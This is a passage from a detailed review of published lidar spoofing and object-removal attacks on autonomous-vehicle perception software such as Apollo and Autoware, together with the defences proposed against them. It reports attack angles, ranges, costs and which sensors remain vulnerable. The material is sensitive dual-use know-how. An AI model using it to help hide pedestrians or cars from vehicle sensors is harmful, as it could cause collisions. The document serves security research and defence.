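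The researchers put the lidar on a stationary Jeep in a parking lot and had a pedestrian cross in front of it, 4 m away. The laser was at the side of the road, 8 m from the lidar. When they ran Autoware on the recorded scans, its count of the pedestrian's points fell to zero as the person entered the attacked region, about 10 seconds into the recording, and recovered after the person left at 27 seconds. CPSec Lab, Rampazzi's group at Florida, gives the attack angle as 8°. That covers only 56 cm at 4 m, so the pedestrian probably walked very slowly or paused inside the region.

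This test used unedited lidar recordings of a real person in sunlight. It is good evidence that the attack can hide a pedestrian from the VLP-16 at close range, but it involved one stationary car and did not use Apollo.

### Angles at which Apollo, PointPillars and Autoware lost an obstacle

For the main comparison of detectors, the team returned to KITTI. It chose 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles between 6 and 28 m away, and deleted a gradually widening wedge of points from each scan. The chosen objects were easier to detect than average, which made the test harder for the attacker. Apollo's mean confidence was 0.95 for the chosen vehicles, compared with 0.83 for randomly selected ones.

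| | Pedestrian | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, confidence below threshold | 2° | 6° |
| Apollo 5.0, confidence below threshold | 3° | 15° |
| Autoware, no points left in the cluster | 8° | 23° |
| All of the object's points removed | 8° | 24° |

Apollo and PointPillars both failed to detect obstacles that still had some points. Autoware kept detecting obstacles after more of their points were removed because it grouped nearby points into clusters instead of using a neural network. The researchers counted the attack on it as successful only when the cluster was empty.

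The order of PointPillars and Apollo depends partly on their confidence thresholds. PointPillars needs a confidence of at least 0.5 to report a vehicle and 0.6 to report a pedestrian. Apollo needs only 0.1, so it is harder to erase an obstacle from its results.

The figures for Apollo may overstate the danger. Apollo sometimes merged the leftover points with a neighbouring obstacle or split them into several small ones. The team recorded a confidence of zero in these cases because Apollo had not detected the original object correctly, but a car might still brake for a fragment of a vehicle.

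These angles are all well within the 45° that the laser achieved indoors. At longer range, the team's equipment removed fewer points, so the comparison is less favourable to an attacker.

### Fusion that needs both sensors to agree

The camera still records a pedestrian the laser has erased from the lidar scan, so camera-lidar fusion ought to help. The team ran three fusion systems on the same 200 objects: Frustum ConvNet and AVOD, which had also been in the frustum study, and Autoware's own fusion software. The table gives the share of objects each system detected with its default settings.

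| | Frustum ConvNet | AVOD | Autoware fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, no attack | 73% | 80% | 63% |
| Pedestrians, 4° | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Pedestrians, 8° | 4% | 3% | 0% |
| Vehicles, no attack | 72% | 82% | 44% |
| Vehicles, 15° | 8% | 6% | 1% |
| Vehicles, 24° | 6% | 8% | 0% |

Autoware's result follows from how it combines lidar and camera detections. It projects each lidar object onto the camera image and confirms an obstacle only if the two detections overlap by at least half. When the lidar object disappears, the camera detection has nothing to match, so Autoware does not confirm the obstacle.

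Frustum ConvNet still needs lidar points to place a 3D box around an object it has found in the image. Under the default settings, a vehicle counts as detected only if its box is accurate. When the researchers averaged the results over looser and stricter accuracy requirements, Frustum ConvNet still detected 29% of vehicles at 24°, down from 78%. The image may therefore have helped it roughly locate some vehicles.

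These rates measure whether a system produced a correct fused box, so they do not show whether a car would have ignored the camera. A carmaker could program a car to slow down for a pedestrian that only the camera detects. The KITTI tests also did not include Apollo's fusion code, whose published version can start tracking an object from a camera detection alone.

### Apollo's response to a vanishing obstacle

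To test how the attack would affect driving, the researchers connected Apollo 5.0 to the LGSVL simulator and gave the car a simulated 64-beam lidar. The car started 55 m from a crosswalk on a single-lane road and accelerated to 32 km/h, the limit in Apollo's settings for that road. A pedestrian or a stationary car was on the crosswalk. The researchers varied the obstacle's position across the road, used attack angles of 5° and 10°, and started the attack at different distances.

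Without an attack, the car reached 32 km/h about 46 m from the obstacle, then slowed steadily and stopped more than 10 m short of it. When the attack erased the obstacle from the scan, Apollo accelerated back towards the speed limit. The team found that a collision was possible even if the obstacle was in the attacked region for only 40% of the drive.

CPSec Lab describes two runs in which the attack covered 5° and began 30 m from the obstacle:

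| | Pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which the obstacle reappeared | 8 m | 17 m |
| Width hidden by 5° at that distance | 0.7 m | 1.5 m |
| Speed at impact | 26 km/h | 16 km/h |

The widths in the middle row come from the formula above and match the obstacles fairly well. A pedestrian stays hidden longer than a car because a narrower strip is enough to cover a person.

Once the obstacle reappears, the car can stop in time only if

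*d* > *v*² / (2*a*)

where *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* is the car's speed and *a* is its deceleration. The published paper prints the inequality the wrong way round, which would mean that a car could avoid a collision only if the obstacle were too close.

At 32 km/h (8.9 m/s), a car needs about 6.1 m to stop if it brakes at 6.5 m/s², the rate implied by the braking distance Shin and colleagues used in 2017. By this measure, the simulated car should have stopped before hitting the other car 17 m away, even if it had taken a second to start braking. To avoid the pedestrian 8 m away, it would have had to start braking within about 0.2 seconds.

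The simulated car slowed far less than this. If it was travelling at 32 km/h when the obstacle reappeared, both impact speeds imply an average deceleration of about 1.7 m/s², including any delay before the brakes took effect. A lower starting speed would mean even weaker braking. At 1.7 m/s², the car would need 23 m to stop. The collision with the stationary car therefore depended on slow or late braking as well as the attack, and a separate emergency braking system might have prevented it.

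The software also idealised the removal by deleting every point in the attacked region, whereas the real equipment missed some and became less effective with distance. The outdoor measurements stopped at 10 m from the laser, but the simulated attacks began up to 50 m from the obstacle, with the laser beside the crosswalk. The simulator could not model fine interference between points at angles below 5°. The team says its detection system merges camera and lidar tracks, but the results do not separate the camera's contribution. The results are good evidence of what Apollo's planner does when an obstacle disappears from its list, but weaker evidence that a roadside laser could make this happen at 32 km/h.

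### Tests with a moving lidar

Hallyburton and colleagues had kept their lidar still when they tested the frustum attack with a laser. The removal team put a VLP-16 on a moving robot and then on a car, and used a camera-based system to keep the laser pointed at the sensor.

| | Robot approaching a pedestrian | Car approaching a traffic cone |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.1 m/s | about 5 km/h |
| All points removed | 85.4% | 83.6% |
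| At least 95% of points removed | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| At least 90% of points removed | 95.9% | 92.7% |

For safety, the team used a cone instead of a person in the car test. The cone was 3 to 5 m from the lidar, and the laser stood beside the car's path, beyond the cone. Most failures came from imprecise aiming.

At 5 km/h, a car covers those 2 m in about 1.4 seconds, enough time for about 14 scans. The three percentages for the car are consistent with 55 scans in total, or roughly four passes, so the sample was probably small, and it covered only one obstacle at walking pace.

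The percentages measure how many points disappeared, not whether driving software missed the obstacle. The KITTI results suggest that losing 90% of the points would usually be enough to make the software miss it, but a person, not Apollo, was driving the car in this test. The test shows that the laser can follow a lidar on a slow vehicle. At 50 km/h, the aiming system would have to track a target moving ten times as fast.

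### Why CARLO made the attack easier

When an obstacle disappears completely, the detector draws no box for CARLO to check. In the removal team's tests on its KITTI samples with the PointPillars detector, the attack succeeded every time once all the points were gone, with or without CARLO.

When a few points remained, PointPillars sometimes still detected the obstacle, but CARLO helped the attacker by classifying the sparse remains as a fake and rejecting them. On average, the attack needed 3.34° to hide a pedestrian from PointPillars alone and 2.7° with CARLO added. For vehicles, the angle fell from 8.77° to 7.98°. The differences are small, but they show that a defence that can only delete obstacles can make real ones easier to hide. The team did not test SVF because no version for pedestrians existed.

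### Looking for shadows without an object

In *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022), Hau, Demetriou and Lupu used shadows, the empty areas behind solid objects in a scan, to find obstacles that a detector had missed.

Their software examines an area 10 m wide and 30 m long in front of the car. It divides a thin layer near the ground into 30 cm cubes and groups the empty ones into shadows. It then traces lines from each shadow back to the lidar and collects the points along those lines. If those points do not belong to any object the detector reported, the software treats them as a hidden obstacle.

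On 7,480 KITTI scans, the method matched 10,259 of 10,426 labelled objects (98.4%) to their shadows. Most of the rest were near the edge of the area, so their shadows fell outside it. The false-positive rate was 11.9%, mostly because of road dividers and traffic lights, which are real objects that KITTI had not labelled. The software estimated an obstacle's distance with an average error of 1.8 m.

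For the test, Hau and colleagues deleted the labels of the target objects and left every lidar point in place, rather than simulating a laser attack. This is a fair model of a printed object like those in MSF-ADV, which the lidar records but the detector misses. It also roughly fits their own 2021 attack if the displaced points stay close to the object. The method took 36.5 seconds per scan, during which a car at 32 km/h would travel more than 300 m, so they suggested using it for later analysis.

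The removal attack breaks the method's main assumption because it leaves an empty area that resembles a shadow but deletes the points that should lead back to the obstacle. The removal team rebuilt the defence and tested it on 40 pedestrians and 40 vehicles after removing all of their points, and the defence detected none of them.

### Two checks for missing points

The team's first proposed defence, Fake Shadow Detection, treats an unexplained shadow as evidence of an attack. It uses the objects that Autoware has clustered to calculate where shadows should fall, then subtracts those shadows from the ones in the scan. If more than about 15 cubic metres of shadow remain, it reports an attack.

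In a test on 80 attacked scans and 80 normal ones, the method caught 91.2% of the attacks but wrongly flagged 17.5% of the normal scans. At ten scans a second, the car would receive almost two false alarms every second. The method also needs the same kind of slow geometric calculation as the one it extends.

The other proposal, the azimuth-based check, is much simpler. It sorts the points by horizontal angle, or azimuth, and looks for a gap of more than 1°. A spinning lidar normally receives at least one echo in almost every horizontal direction, if only from the road, but the removal attack clears all the points across its attack angle, including those from the ground and from objects above or behind the target. The position of the gap also shows the direction and width of the attack.

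| | Normal scans accepted | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Shadow Detection, KITTI | 82.5% of 80 | 91.2% of 80 |
| Azimuth check, KITTI | 99.98% of about 7,480 | 100% of 3,000 |
| Azimuth check, recorded with the laser | 100% of 75 | 100% of 611 |

The azimuth check took 7.9 milliseconds per scan, fast enough for a lidar that produces ten scans a second. A false-alarm rate of 0.02% would mean about one false alarm every eight minutes. A car could reduce false alarms by waiting for a gap to appear in two or three scans in a row.

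These are the strongest results of any defence in the Michigan work, partly because the attack is conspicuous in the raw data. The check may not work against an attacker who knows about it. The tested attacks cleared the full height of the scan, and a more selective attack that left some points in every direction would not produce a gap. The researchers acknowledge that the check cannot detect fake vehicles or the 2021 Imperial College attack, both of which leave points in the scan. The alarm also does not restore the missing obstacle, so the car would still have to choose between slowing down and relying on its other sensors.

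### Cars with more than one lidar

The researchers list several limits of their attack. They targeted a single spinning lidar, not several lidars at once or a solid-state lidar, which has no spinning parts. The attack is weaker and harder to synchronise at longer distances, because the lidar's beams are farther apart and the attacker's light spreads out. Attacking a faster car would require more precise aiming, and an attacker would also need a tracking system that recognises more than one model of lidar.

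Many self-driving cars have several lidars with overlapping views. In 2025, Lee and colleagues at Southern Methodist University in Dallas tested how this affects both removal attacks by simulating a car with one, two or three VLP-16 sensors and Autoware's CenterPoint detector. Autoware and Apollo both combine the points from all their lidars before detection, so a second sensor can fill the gap that an attack leaves in the first sensor's data.

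With an attack angle of 40°, the Physical Removal Attack hid vehicles about 65% less often from two lidars than from one, and 83% less often from three. For the 2021 attack with 400 displaced points, the reductions were about 75% and 83%. The results for pedestrians are unreliable because the detector rarely found the simulated pedestrians with a single lidar, even without an attack.

The simulation assumed that the laser affected only the central sensor. In the two-lidar version, the sensors were 7 cm apart, so a real laser spot might reach both. The attacker would still have to match each sensor's timing, and the researchers knew of no published attack that had done so. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023) proposes using a second lidar to detect removal as well as compensate for it, and also assumes that the attacker can reach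 only one lidar.

The removal team told the lidar makers and the developers of the driving software about its findings. It expected other spinning lidars to have the same weakness because they use similar filters, but it ran its laser experiments only on the VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues soon reported a different removal attack that also worked on newer sensors (*WIP*, 2023).

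## 2023 to 2026: newer lidars and cars at road speed

The Physical Removal Attack works only if the attacker can predict when the lidar will fire. The VLP-16 fires predictably, and it was the only lidar the Michigan group and its partners spoofed with a laser. Cao and colleagues spoofed 60 stable points on it, and Sun and colleagues spoofed 200. The removal tests used it at 5 km/h, slower than most cars drive. Many newer lidars are less predictable.

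Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, and Keio University in Japan tested spoofing attacks on newer lidars and on cars at road speed. The group includes Takami Sato, Yuki Hayakawa, Kentaro Yoshioka and Qi Alfred Chen, who was the main outside partner in the early Michigan studies. They found that newer lidars largely prevent an attacker from adding an object of a chosen shape, but that a cruder attack, which removes objects from the lidar's view, still works on most of them, even when the car is moving at 60 km/h. Apollo's detector was a target in all three of the group's main studies, but the researchers did not fire a laser at a car that Apollo was driving in any of them.

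### How newer lidars resist spoofing

Lidars that operate close together can pick up each other's pulses. Manufacturers added features to reduce this interference, and the same features make spoofing harder.

Timing randomisation varies the interval between pulses. If an attacker misjudges the firing time by 5 nanoseconds, the false point lands 75 cm from the intended distance, and a 100-nanosecond error moves it 15 m. Each point has a different error, so a car-shaped pattern spreads out along the beams.

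Pulse fingerprinting marks a lidar's pulses so that the sensor can recognise its own echoes. Manufacturers publish few details, but the sensors the group measured send two pulses for each distance measurement and vary the interval between them. The sensor accepts an echo only if the interval matches.

Some lidars also fire several lasers at once. The attacker's beam is too wide to hit just one receiver, so the false points appear in groups. On the VLP-32c, which fires two lasers at a time, the false points always appeared in pairs at the same distance. This disrupts shapes the attacker has carefully designed, but the attacker can still inject false points.

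A fingerprint with more pulses would be harder to imitate, but eye safety limits the total light a lidar can emit. Sato and colleagues estimate that dividing this light among *N* pulses reduces the sensor's range to about 1/√*N* of its original, so a four-pulse fingerprint would halve the range. Timing randomisation does not reduce range, and they recommend it for all future lidars.

### Measurements on seven sensors

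The group's main measurement study covered nine lidars and gave spoofing figures for seven. To remove real points from the lidar's data, it used the group's own attack, high-frequency removal, which floods the sensor with pulses so that the attacker doesn't have to predict when it will fire. The sensor receives many false echoes along with the real ones, so it records points at random distances or not at all.

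The table shows how many false points the team added for each sensor and how many real points high-frequency removal deleted. The percentages are the share of points removed within the affected angle.

| Lidar | Protection | False points added | Real points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | none | 6,523, in a chosen pattern | 5,358 (78%) |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | fires two lasers at once | 9,711, in pairs | 8,778 (72%) |
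| Livox Horizon | timing randomisation | 19,182, scattered | about 19,200 (80%) |
| Robosense Helios | timing randomisation | 3,203, scattered | 4,108 (25%) |
| Intel L515 | timing randomisation | 321, scattered | about 206,000 (91%) |
| Ouster OS1-32 | timing randomisation | 28, scattered | 28 (44%) |
| Hesai XT32 | pulse fingerprinting | 113, scattered | 113 (2%) |

The team could reproduce a chosen pattern on only one of the seven lidars, the VLP-16. Adv-LiDAR, the car-shaped traces of 2020 and the frustum attack all rely on this ability. Even on the VLP-16, individual points were off by about 10 cm, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 cm between scans.

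The Physical Removal Attack also failed on the newer sensors because it requires the same predictable timing. The XT32 has a second advantage. Its minimum range is zero, so it may have no region close to the sensor where false points disappear.

Some of the low figures do not indicate good protection. The team had no laser that matched the OS1-32's wavelength, so the 28 points are weak evidence of how well its timing randomisation works. The Helios has an unusually tall field of view, but in the central part, where other vehicles would appear, the attack removed about as large a share of points as on the other sensors.

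The Physical Removal Attack team had reported that its equipment became weaker with distance and in daylight. Sato and colleagues blamed this decline on poorly adjusted optics. In their own test at 10 m, they placed 6,514 points outdoors, slightly more than the 6,131 they placed indoors. However, their paper gives the outdoor light level as 70 lux, which is dimmer than a normal office. Unless that is a misprint for 70,000 lux, the test shows little about how well the attack works in bright sunlight.

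### Scattered points and Apollo's detector

The team simulated each sensor's timing randomisation on a fake vehicle 0 to 14 m ahead in a KITTI scene to find out whether the scattered points could still look like a car. They tested five versions of PointPillars trained on different data, including the version in Apollo 6.0.

| Training data | No randomisation | Helios randomisation | Average for five sensors with randomisation |
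|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 6.0 | 88% | 48% | 10% |
| Waymo | 100% | 26% | 16% |
| KITTI | 100% | 2% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Randomisation protected Apollo's version well in most cases but gave no protection to the one trained on nuScenes. The Lyft and nuScenes versions could detect a vehicle from only ten points, so a scattered pattern probably still left enough points in the right place. The researchers also used a loose test of success, counting any overlap between the detected box and the intended position.

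They concluded that stronger randomisation gives better protection, but in the KITTI version the attack succeeded 2% of the time with the Helios, which varies its timing least, and 60% of the time with the Leddar Pixell, which varies it most.

The simulation may also have exaggerated the scattering. The team measured a spread of about 5 nanoseconds in the Helios's timing, which corresponds to 0.75 m, but reported 1.5 m and used that figure in the tests. The distances for the other sensors are also about twice what their timing implies. The Helios results are the most doubtful, because its error is small enough that halving it could leave a recognisable car.

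Fingerprinting gave little protection against false objects. The team modelled the XT32 by keeping 100 randomly chosen points of the fake vehicle, and the attack success rate fell by only 3% on average. Detectors accept cars with few points, the weakness the 2020 attack exploited.

### Removal without predicting the lidar

Removing an object requires much less control than adding one, because a real car can disappear if its lidar points move almost anywhere else, while a fake car needs points in roughly the right shape.

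The group first reported high-frequency removal at a workshop in February 2023. Sato and colleagues put a VLP-16 about 5 m from five real cars and ran Apollo 6.0's PointPillars on the scans. It detected all five cars without the attack and none during it, in 100 consecutive scans over ten seconds. The attack also removed 80% of the points on an unnamed newer lidar with timing randomisation. The figures for that sensor match those the group later published for the Livox Horizon.

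These were recordings of real cars, and Apollo's network processed them without software edits to the points. But everything was stationary, and the 100 scans of the same scene were not independent, so they amount to one successful demonstration.

For the larger study, the team used Apollo 7.0 and the LGSVL simulator to simulate how the attack affected driving. The car approached a stationary saloon at 40 km/h, and the attack began when the two were a set distance apart. The table gives the number of collisions in ten runs.

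| Simulated sensor and attack | Began at 10 m | Began at 15 m | Began at 18 m or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16, Physical Removal Attack | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| VLP-16, high-frequency removal | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| VLP-32c, high-frequency removal | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Helios, high-frequency removal | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| XT32, high-frequency removal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Apollo stopped safely in every run without an attack. The cruder attack caused about as many collisions as the precise one, and timing randomisation on the Helios did not prevent them. An attack that started at 10 m was usually too late to cause a collision, probably because Apollo had already slowed down.

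Fingerprinting prevented every collision in the simulated runs with the XT32, although the attack still hid a car from a detector in up to 32% of the single-scan tests. Missing a car briefly does not cause a collision if the tracker keeps the car in its list. The simulated attack needed no aiming, so these runs show how Apollo responds to a removal attack, but not whether someone could carry one out on a road.

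### Overcoming the fingerprint

In 2025, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, described an adaptive version of high-frequency removal that overcame the XT32's protection. The attack concentrates its pulses on the part of the scan containing the target, which makes them more likely to match the fingerprint by chance.

In stationary tests, the older attack removed at most 20% of the points on two Hesai sensors that use fingerprinting, the XT32 and AT128. The adaptive version removed 96% of the points on the XT32 and all of them on the AT128, within an area 20° wide and 16° high. The older attack already worked on a third sensor, the Livox Mid-360.

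The researchers then tested the attack on the XT32 outdoors, with a real car 12 m away. Apollo 6.0's PointPillars missed the car 98% of the time over 15 seconds. The attack was less effective over wider areas, removing only 38% of the XT32's points at 60°.

The adaptive attack is less simple than the older one because the attacker must know roughly where the lidar is scanning. To do this, the attacker has to keep detecting the sensor's pulses, which caused problems on the road.

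### A pedestrian at 60 km/h

The main difficulty in spoofing a moving car's lidar is aiming. At 100 m, a laser aimed 1° off misses by about 1.7 m, far more than the width of a lidar. The researchers rebuilt the kind of camera-based detection that the Physical Removal Attack team had used, and it found the sensor at 5 m but not at 10 m. The researchers' own aiming system followed a car from 110 m away.

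The team tested it on a private road. A person drove the car towards a pedestrian who stood 2 m to the side of the lane. The laser equipment was 10 m from the pedestrian. They made four passes at each speed from 10 to 60 km/h and ran detectors on the recorded scans.

Livox's detector processed the Livox Horizon scans, and Apollo 6.0's PointPillars processed the AT128 scans. The attack on the Horizon was ordinary high-frequency removal, and the attack on the AT128 was the adaptive version. The table shows how often each detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h. The figures without an attack are 100% minus the published detection rates.

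| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128 with Apollo, no attack | AT128 with Apollo, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

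Without the attack, the Horizon's detector found the pedestrian in every scan between 10 and 40 m. The attack hid the person almost completely until the car was 20 m away, which the researchers give as the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. Higher speeds did not make the attack noticeably less successful.

The sample was small, though. At 60 km/h a car covers 10 m in 0.6 seconds. At ten scans a second, the lidar makes about six scans in that time, or 24 over four passes. The 96% probably means the detector found the pedestrian in one scan out of 24. Even if those scans were independent, the true rate could be as low as about 79%.

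The Apollo results are convincing only at longer distances. Beyond 50 m, the detector found the pedestrian every time without the attack and never with it. Between 20 and 30 m, it missed the person about half the time with or without the attack, so the reported 50% success rate is no evidence that the attack worked at that distance. Closer than 10 m, Apollo missed the pedestrian less often under attack than without it. The study doesn't explain this, but small samples may be the cause.

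Sato and colleagues attribute the weaker results at close range to scans in which their equipment missed the lidar's pulses and so did not start the attack. The network's detection rates were poor even without an attack, possibly because Baidu trained it on scans from a different type of lidar than the AT128.

They also added a false wall in runs at 60 km/h, but used the older VLP-32c lidar because the attack requires predictable timing. When the wall was 20 to 30 m from the car, it had an average of 1,016 points across 10.4°, which is about 4.5 m at a distance of 25 m and wider than a traffic lane. At 50 to 60 m, it had an average of 248 points. The team considered hard braking inevitable, but did not report how often a detector recognised the wall in these runs.

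### A car driven by Autoware

In the 2025 study, the group also attacked a vehicle controlled by driving software, which it describes as a first. The vehicle was a small development platform that ran Autoware.ai and carried a VLP-32c lidar.

In the removal test, the car drove towards an inflatable model of an SUV at up to 5 km/h. Without the attack, the car stopped 7 m short of the model. With the attack, the car did not detect the model and hit it. In the other test, the car drove at up to 15 km/h, stopped in front of a false wall, and stayed there for as long as the attack continued.

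In these tests, a real laser changed the data from a moving lidar, and the driving software acted on the result. The 2019 Michigan team had carried out these steps separately. The combined tests are therefore better evidence of a practical threat than any simulation. But the speeds were low, the tests took place at night, and the study does not report how many times they were repeated. The sensor was an older model, and Autoware used clustering instead of a neural network. The results cannot show how a complete Apollo vehicle would react.

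### Adding and removing objects in newer detectors

Zhang and colleagues also simulated removal on the nine newer detectors they had tested with false vehicles. They based the removal rates on the 2025 measurements, including scans when the laser did not fire.

| | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a vehicle with 500 to 1,000 points, fixed on the road | 32% | 54% |
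| Removing points across 10° | 68% | 90% |
| Removing points across 20° | 94% | 100% |
| Removing points across 60° | 50% | 77% |

Removal worked less well across 60° than across 20° because the real equipment left about 10% of the points at 60° and almost none at 20°. The more accurate detectors were generally less affected by missing points but easier to fool with false ones. LoGoNet, the only model that also used camera images, still lost the target in 84% of cases at 10° and 100% at 20°.

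The scoring exaggerates the gap between adding and removing objects. If a detector's box fell short of the required 70% overlap, the team counted a real vehicle as hidden but a false vehicle as a failed attack. The removal rates also include vehicles that a detector might have missed without an attack.

Removal attacks still have the better record outside the laboratory. They have worked on newer sensors, at 60 km/h and with real pedestrians and cars, while the road tests of false objects used an older lidar and a simple wall. However, a false object may need to appear only briefly to make a car brake, whereas a removal attack has to continue until the car can no longer stop in time.

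Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on a version of CenterPoint that combines four successive scans, with points removed across 40°. The attack succeeded about 47% of the time when only the latest scan was affected and about 90% when all four were. When the attack was interrupted and the latest scan was clean, the rate dropped to about 15%, even though the other three were still missing points.

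### How practical is a roadside attack?

*SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, concludes that lidar removal leads to a collision only if the attack is nearly continuous, it lasts until the car is close to the target, and the car relies on its lidar more than on its other sensors. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a study of malware hidden inside a lidar, argues that spoofing from outside is hard to sustain against moving vehicles because it needs precise aiming, exact timing and continuous contact with the sensor.

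The 2025 road tests weaken part of this argument, because high-frequency removal does not need exact timing and the equipment followed a car at 60 km/h. The special equipment cost about $2,300, and the team also used a laptop and general laboratory instruments worth about $11,000.

The tests were still easier than an attack in traffic. The road was straight and flat, the team knew the lidar's height, and the aiming system could turn only from side to side and follow only one lidar. Sato and colleagues think several sets of equipment could attack several lidars at once, but they did not try it. They informed companies that develop highly automated cars before publication. They also noted that private fleets such as Waymo's might have their own protections.

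Some newer attacks don't need to imitate the lidar's light. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) uses electromagnetic interference to disturb the sensor's internal circuits. Zhang and colleagues report that it added 16,000 points.

### Detecting the flood and recovering the scene

High-frequency removal should be easy to detect because it leaves a random scatter of points. Sato and colleagues suggest measuring this randomness and slowing the car when it is too high. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) extended the road study with a detection method. According to *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026), this method looks for the attack's frequency pattern in the lidar's raw timing data. Like the azimuth-based check, it only raises an alarm.

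In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the missing points. A lidar normally keeps only one peak, usually the strongest, from the light each receiver collects, and discards the rest. During an attack, the discarded part often still contains the real echo.

Their method, PULSAR-Net, uses the fact that many newer lidars operate several receivers at once. The attacker's light produces the same pattern in all of them, while real echoes differ because each beam hits a different part of the scene. Simply subtracting the shared pattern worked poorly, so the researchers trained a neural network to identify the attack pulses. The cleaned signal is

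*A′* = *A* × (1 − *M*)

where *A* is the recorded signal and *M* is 1 wherever the network finds an attack pulse and 0 elsewhere. The software then computes the points from the strongest remaining peaks.

The team trained the network on simulated attacks and tested it with a production-ready lidar developed with a major supplier. The network recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles in stationary tests and 73% in driving tests. This is the strongest result so far for a defence against flooding, because the network restores the obstacles as well as detecting the attack. However, it works only on sensors that make the full signal available.

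Nonaka and colleagues, also at Keio, built a prototype lidar chip with a stronger fingerprint. It varies both the interval between two pulses and their relative brightness. The sensor accepts an echo only if

|Δ*t′* − Δ*t*| ≤ *τ* and |*r′* − *r*| ≤ *ε*

Here Δ*t* and *r* are the interval and brightness ratio of the pulses the lidar sent, Δ*t′* and *r′* are those of the pulses it received, and *τ* and *ε* are the permitted errors. The ratio is useful because both pulses travel the same path and lose the same share of their light, which leaves it unchanged. As an invented example, if random pulses matched the interval one time in five and the ratio one time in ten, they would match both only one time in 50.

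With a pedestrian 40 m away, the attack ruined every measurement without the new fingerprint, while 73% survived with it. The team ran the experiment indoors and did not run the complete defence on the chip. Instead, they scanned the scene twice with different laser strengths and applied the brightness check to the recordings afterwards. They tested only the original high-frequency attack, and say that stopping an attacker who returns the lidar's own pulses would require another defence.

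*D-SLAMSpoof* proposes protecting localisation by comparing the movement estimated from lidar scans with readings from the car's inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and do not depend on light.

A more fundamental change would be to use frequency-modulated lidar, which sends a continuous beam whose frequency changes steadily and measures distance by mixing the returning light with a copy of the light it sent. Light from another laser does not normally match that copy, so Nonaka and colleagues consider these sensors inherently more selective, but they say that cost and complexity have limited their use in cars. The Irvine and Keio road tests and sensor measurements did not include a frequency-modulated lidar, so they do not show how well one would resist a deliberate attack.

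## How far the released Apollo software stands for cars in service

The Michigan group tested parts of Baidu's released code and argued that the results mattered for production vehicles. Researchers at Michigan, Irvine and Keio never attacked a car that Apollo was driving. The 2019 project page, *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based AV Perception*, describes the target as perception in a "Production-Grade AV". Sun and colleagues call the Apollo 5.0 network "industry-level", and the MSF-ADV team, Cao and colleagues, call Apollo and Autoware "industry-grade". It is much harder to show that an attack on Apollo would work on a commercial car than to show that Apollo resembles commercial software.

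### What each study tested

The table covers the group's four laser attacks and MSF-ADV, which used printed objects. "Edited" means that the researchers used software to add or remove points or to insert an object.

| Attack | Apollo software | Real sensor | Scans given to the detectors | Driving simulator | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-LiDAR, 2019 | 2.5 network; 3.0 for driving decisions | VLP-16, indoors | Baidu's 64-beam road recording, edited | Sim-control, without vehicle physics | none |
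| Car-shaped traces, 2020 | 5.0 network | VLP-16, indoors | KITTI, 64-beam, edited | none | none |
| MSF-ADV, 2021 | 2.5 and 5.5 lidar networks, 5.5 camera network; 5.0 for driving | HDL-64E on a road; VLP-16 and phone camera on a miniature road | KITTI, edited; recordings of printed objects | LGSVL | carried the lidar, with a person driving |
| Frustum attack, 2021 | release not stated | VLP-16, stationary | KITTI, edited; for Apollo, a simulated 32-beam recording, edited | LGSVL, replaying Apollo's commands | target only |
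| Physical Removal Attack, 2023 | 5.0 | VLP-16, indoors and outdoors | KITTI, edited; simulated 64-beam scans, edited; for Autoware, unedited recordings | LGSVL | carried the lidar at about 5 km/h, with a person driving |

The simulators differ in how much of the driving software they test. In 2019, Apollo only replayed a recording. According to the project page by Cao and colleagues, LGSVL generated new sensor data for MSF-ADV as the car moved, and Apollo ran its localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control modules together. This is the most complete test of Apollo in the table, although the car, road and sensors were all virtual.

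The virtual car was a 2017 Lincoln MKZ. The University at Buffalo has a real autonomous MKZ, and Kaiser (2024) reports that researchers have used it to test vulnerabilities to attack. One possible attack from that research uses 3D-printed objects to hide a vehicle from radar. Tests on a car like this could come closer to road conditions than the simulations did, but it would still be a research vehicle with its own software and sensors.

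### The case for generalising

Researchers can only test software they can get, and in 2021 Apollo and Autoware were the only complete open-source driving systems, according to Cao and colleagues. They also point out that both can be installed on real vehicle models and used to drive them on public roads. This makes Apollo a better target than a detector that exists only in a research paper.

Companies and public projects also share detector designs. *The Phantom of LiDAR-based Perception* notes that PointPillars, which both Autoware and Apollo adopted, came from a company that had launched a robotaxi service in Singapore. A weakness in such a design could plausibly affect several companies.

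The best evidence that the Apollo results generalise is the 2020 finding that three families of detector ignored occlusion. Only two of the three models were trained on KITTI, so the flaw did not depend on a single training set. Sun and colleagues expected it in any model with a similar high-level design, and later tests on newer detectors support that expectation.

The removal attack in *You Can't See Me* generalises because it depends on the lidar and its filters rather than on the detector, but it generalises only to lidars with predictable timing.

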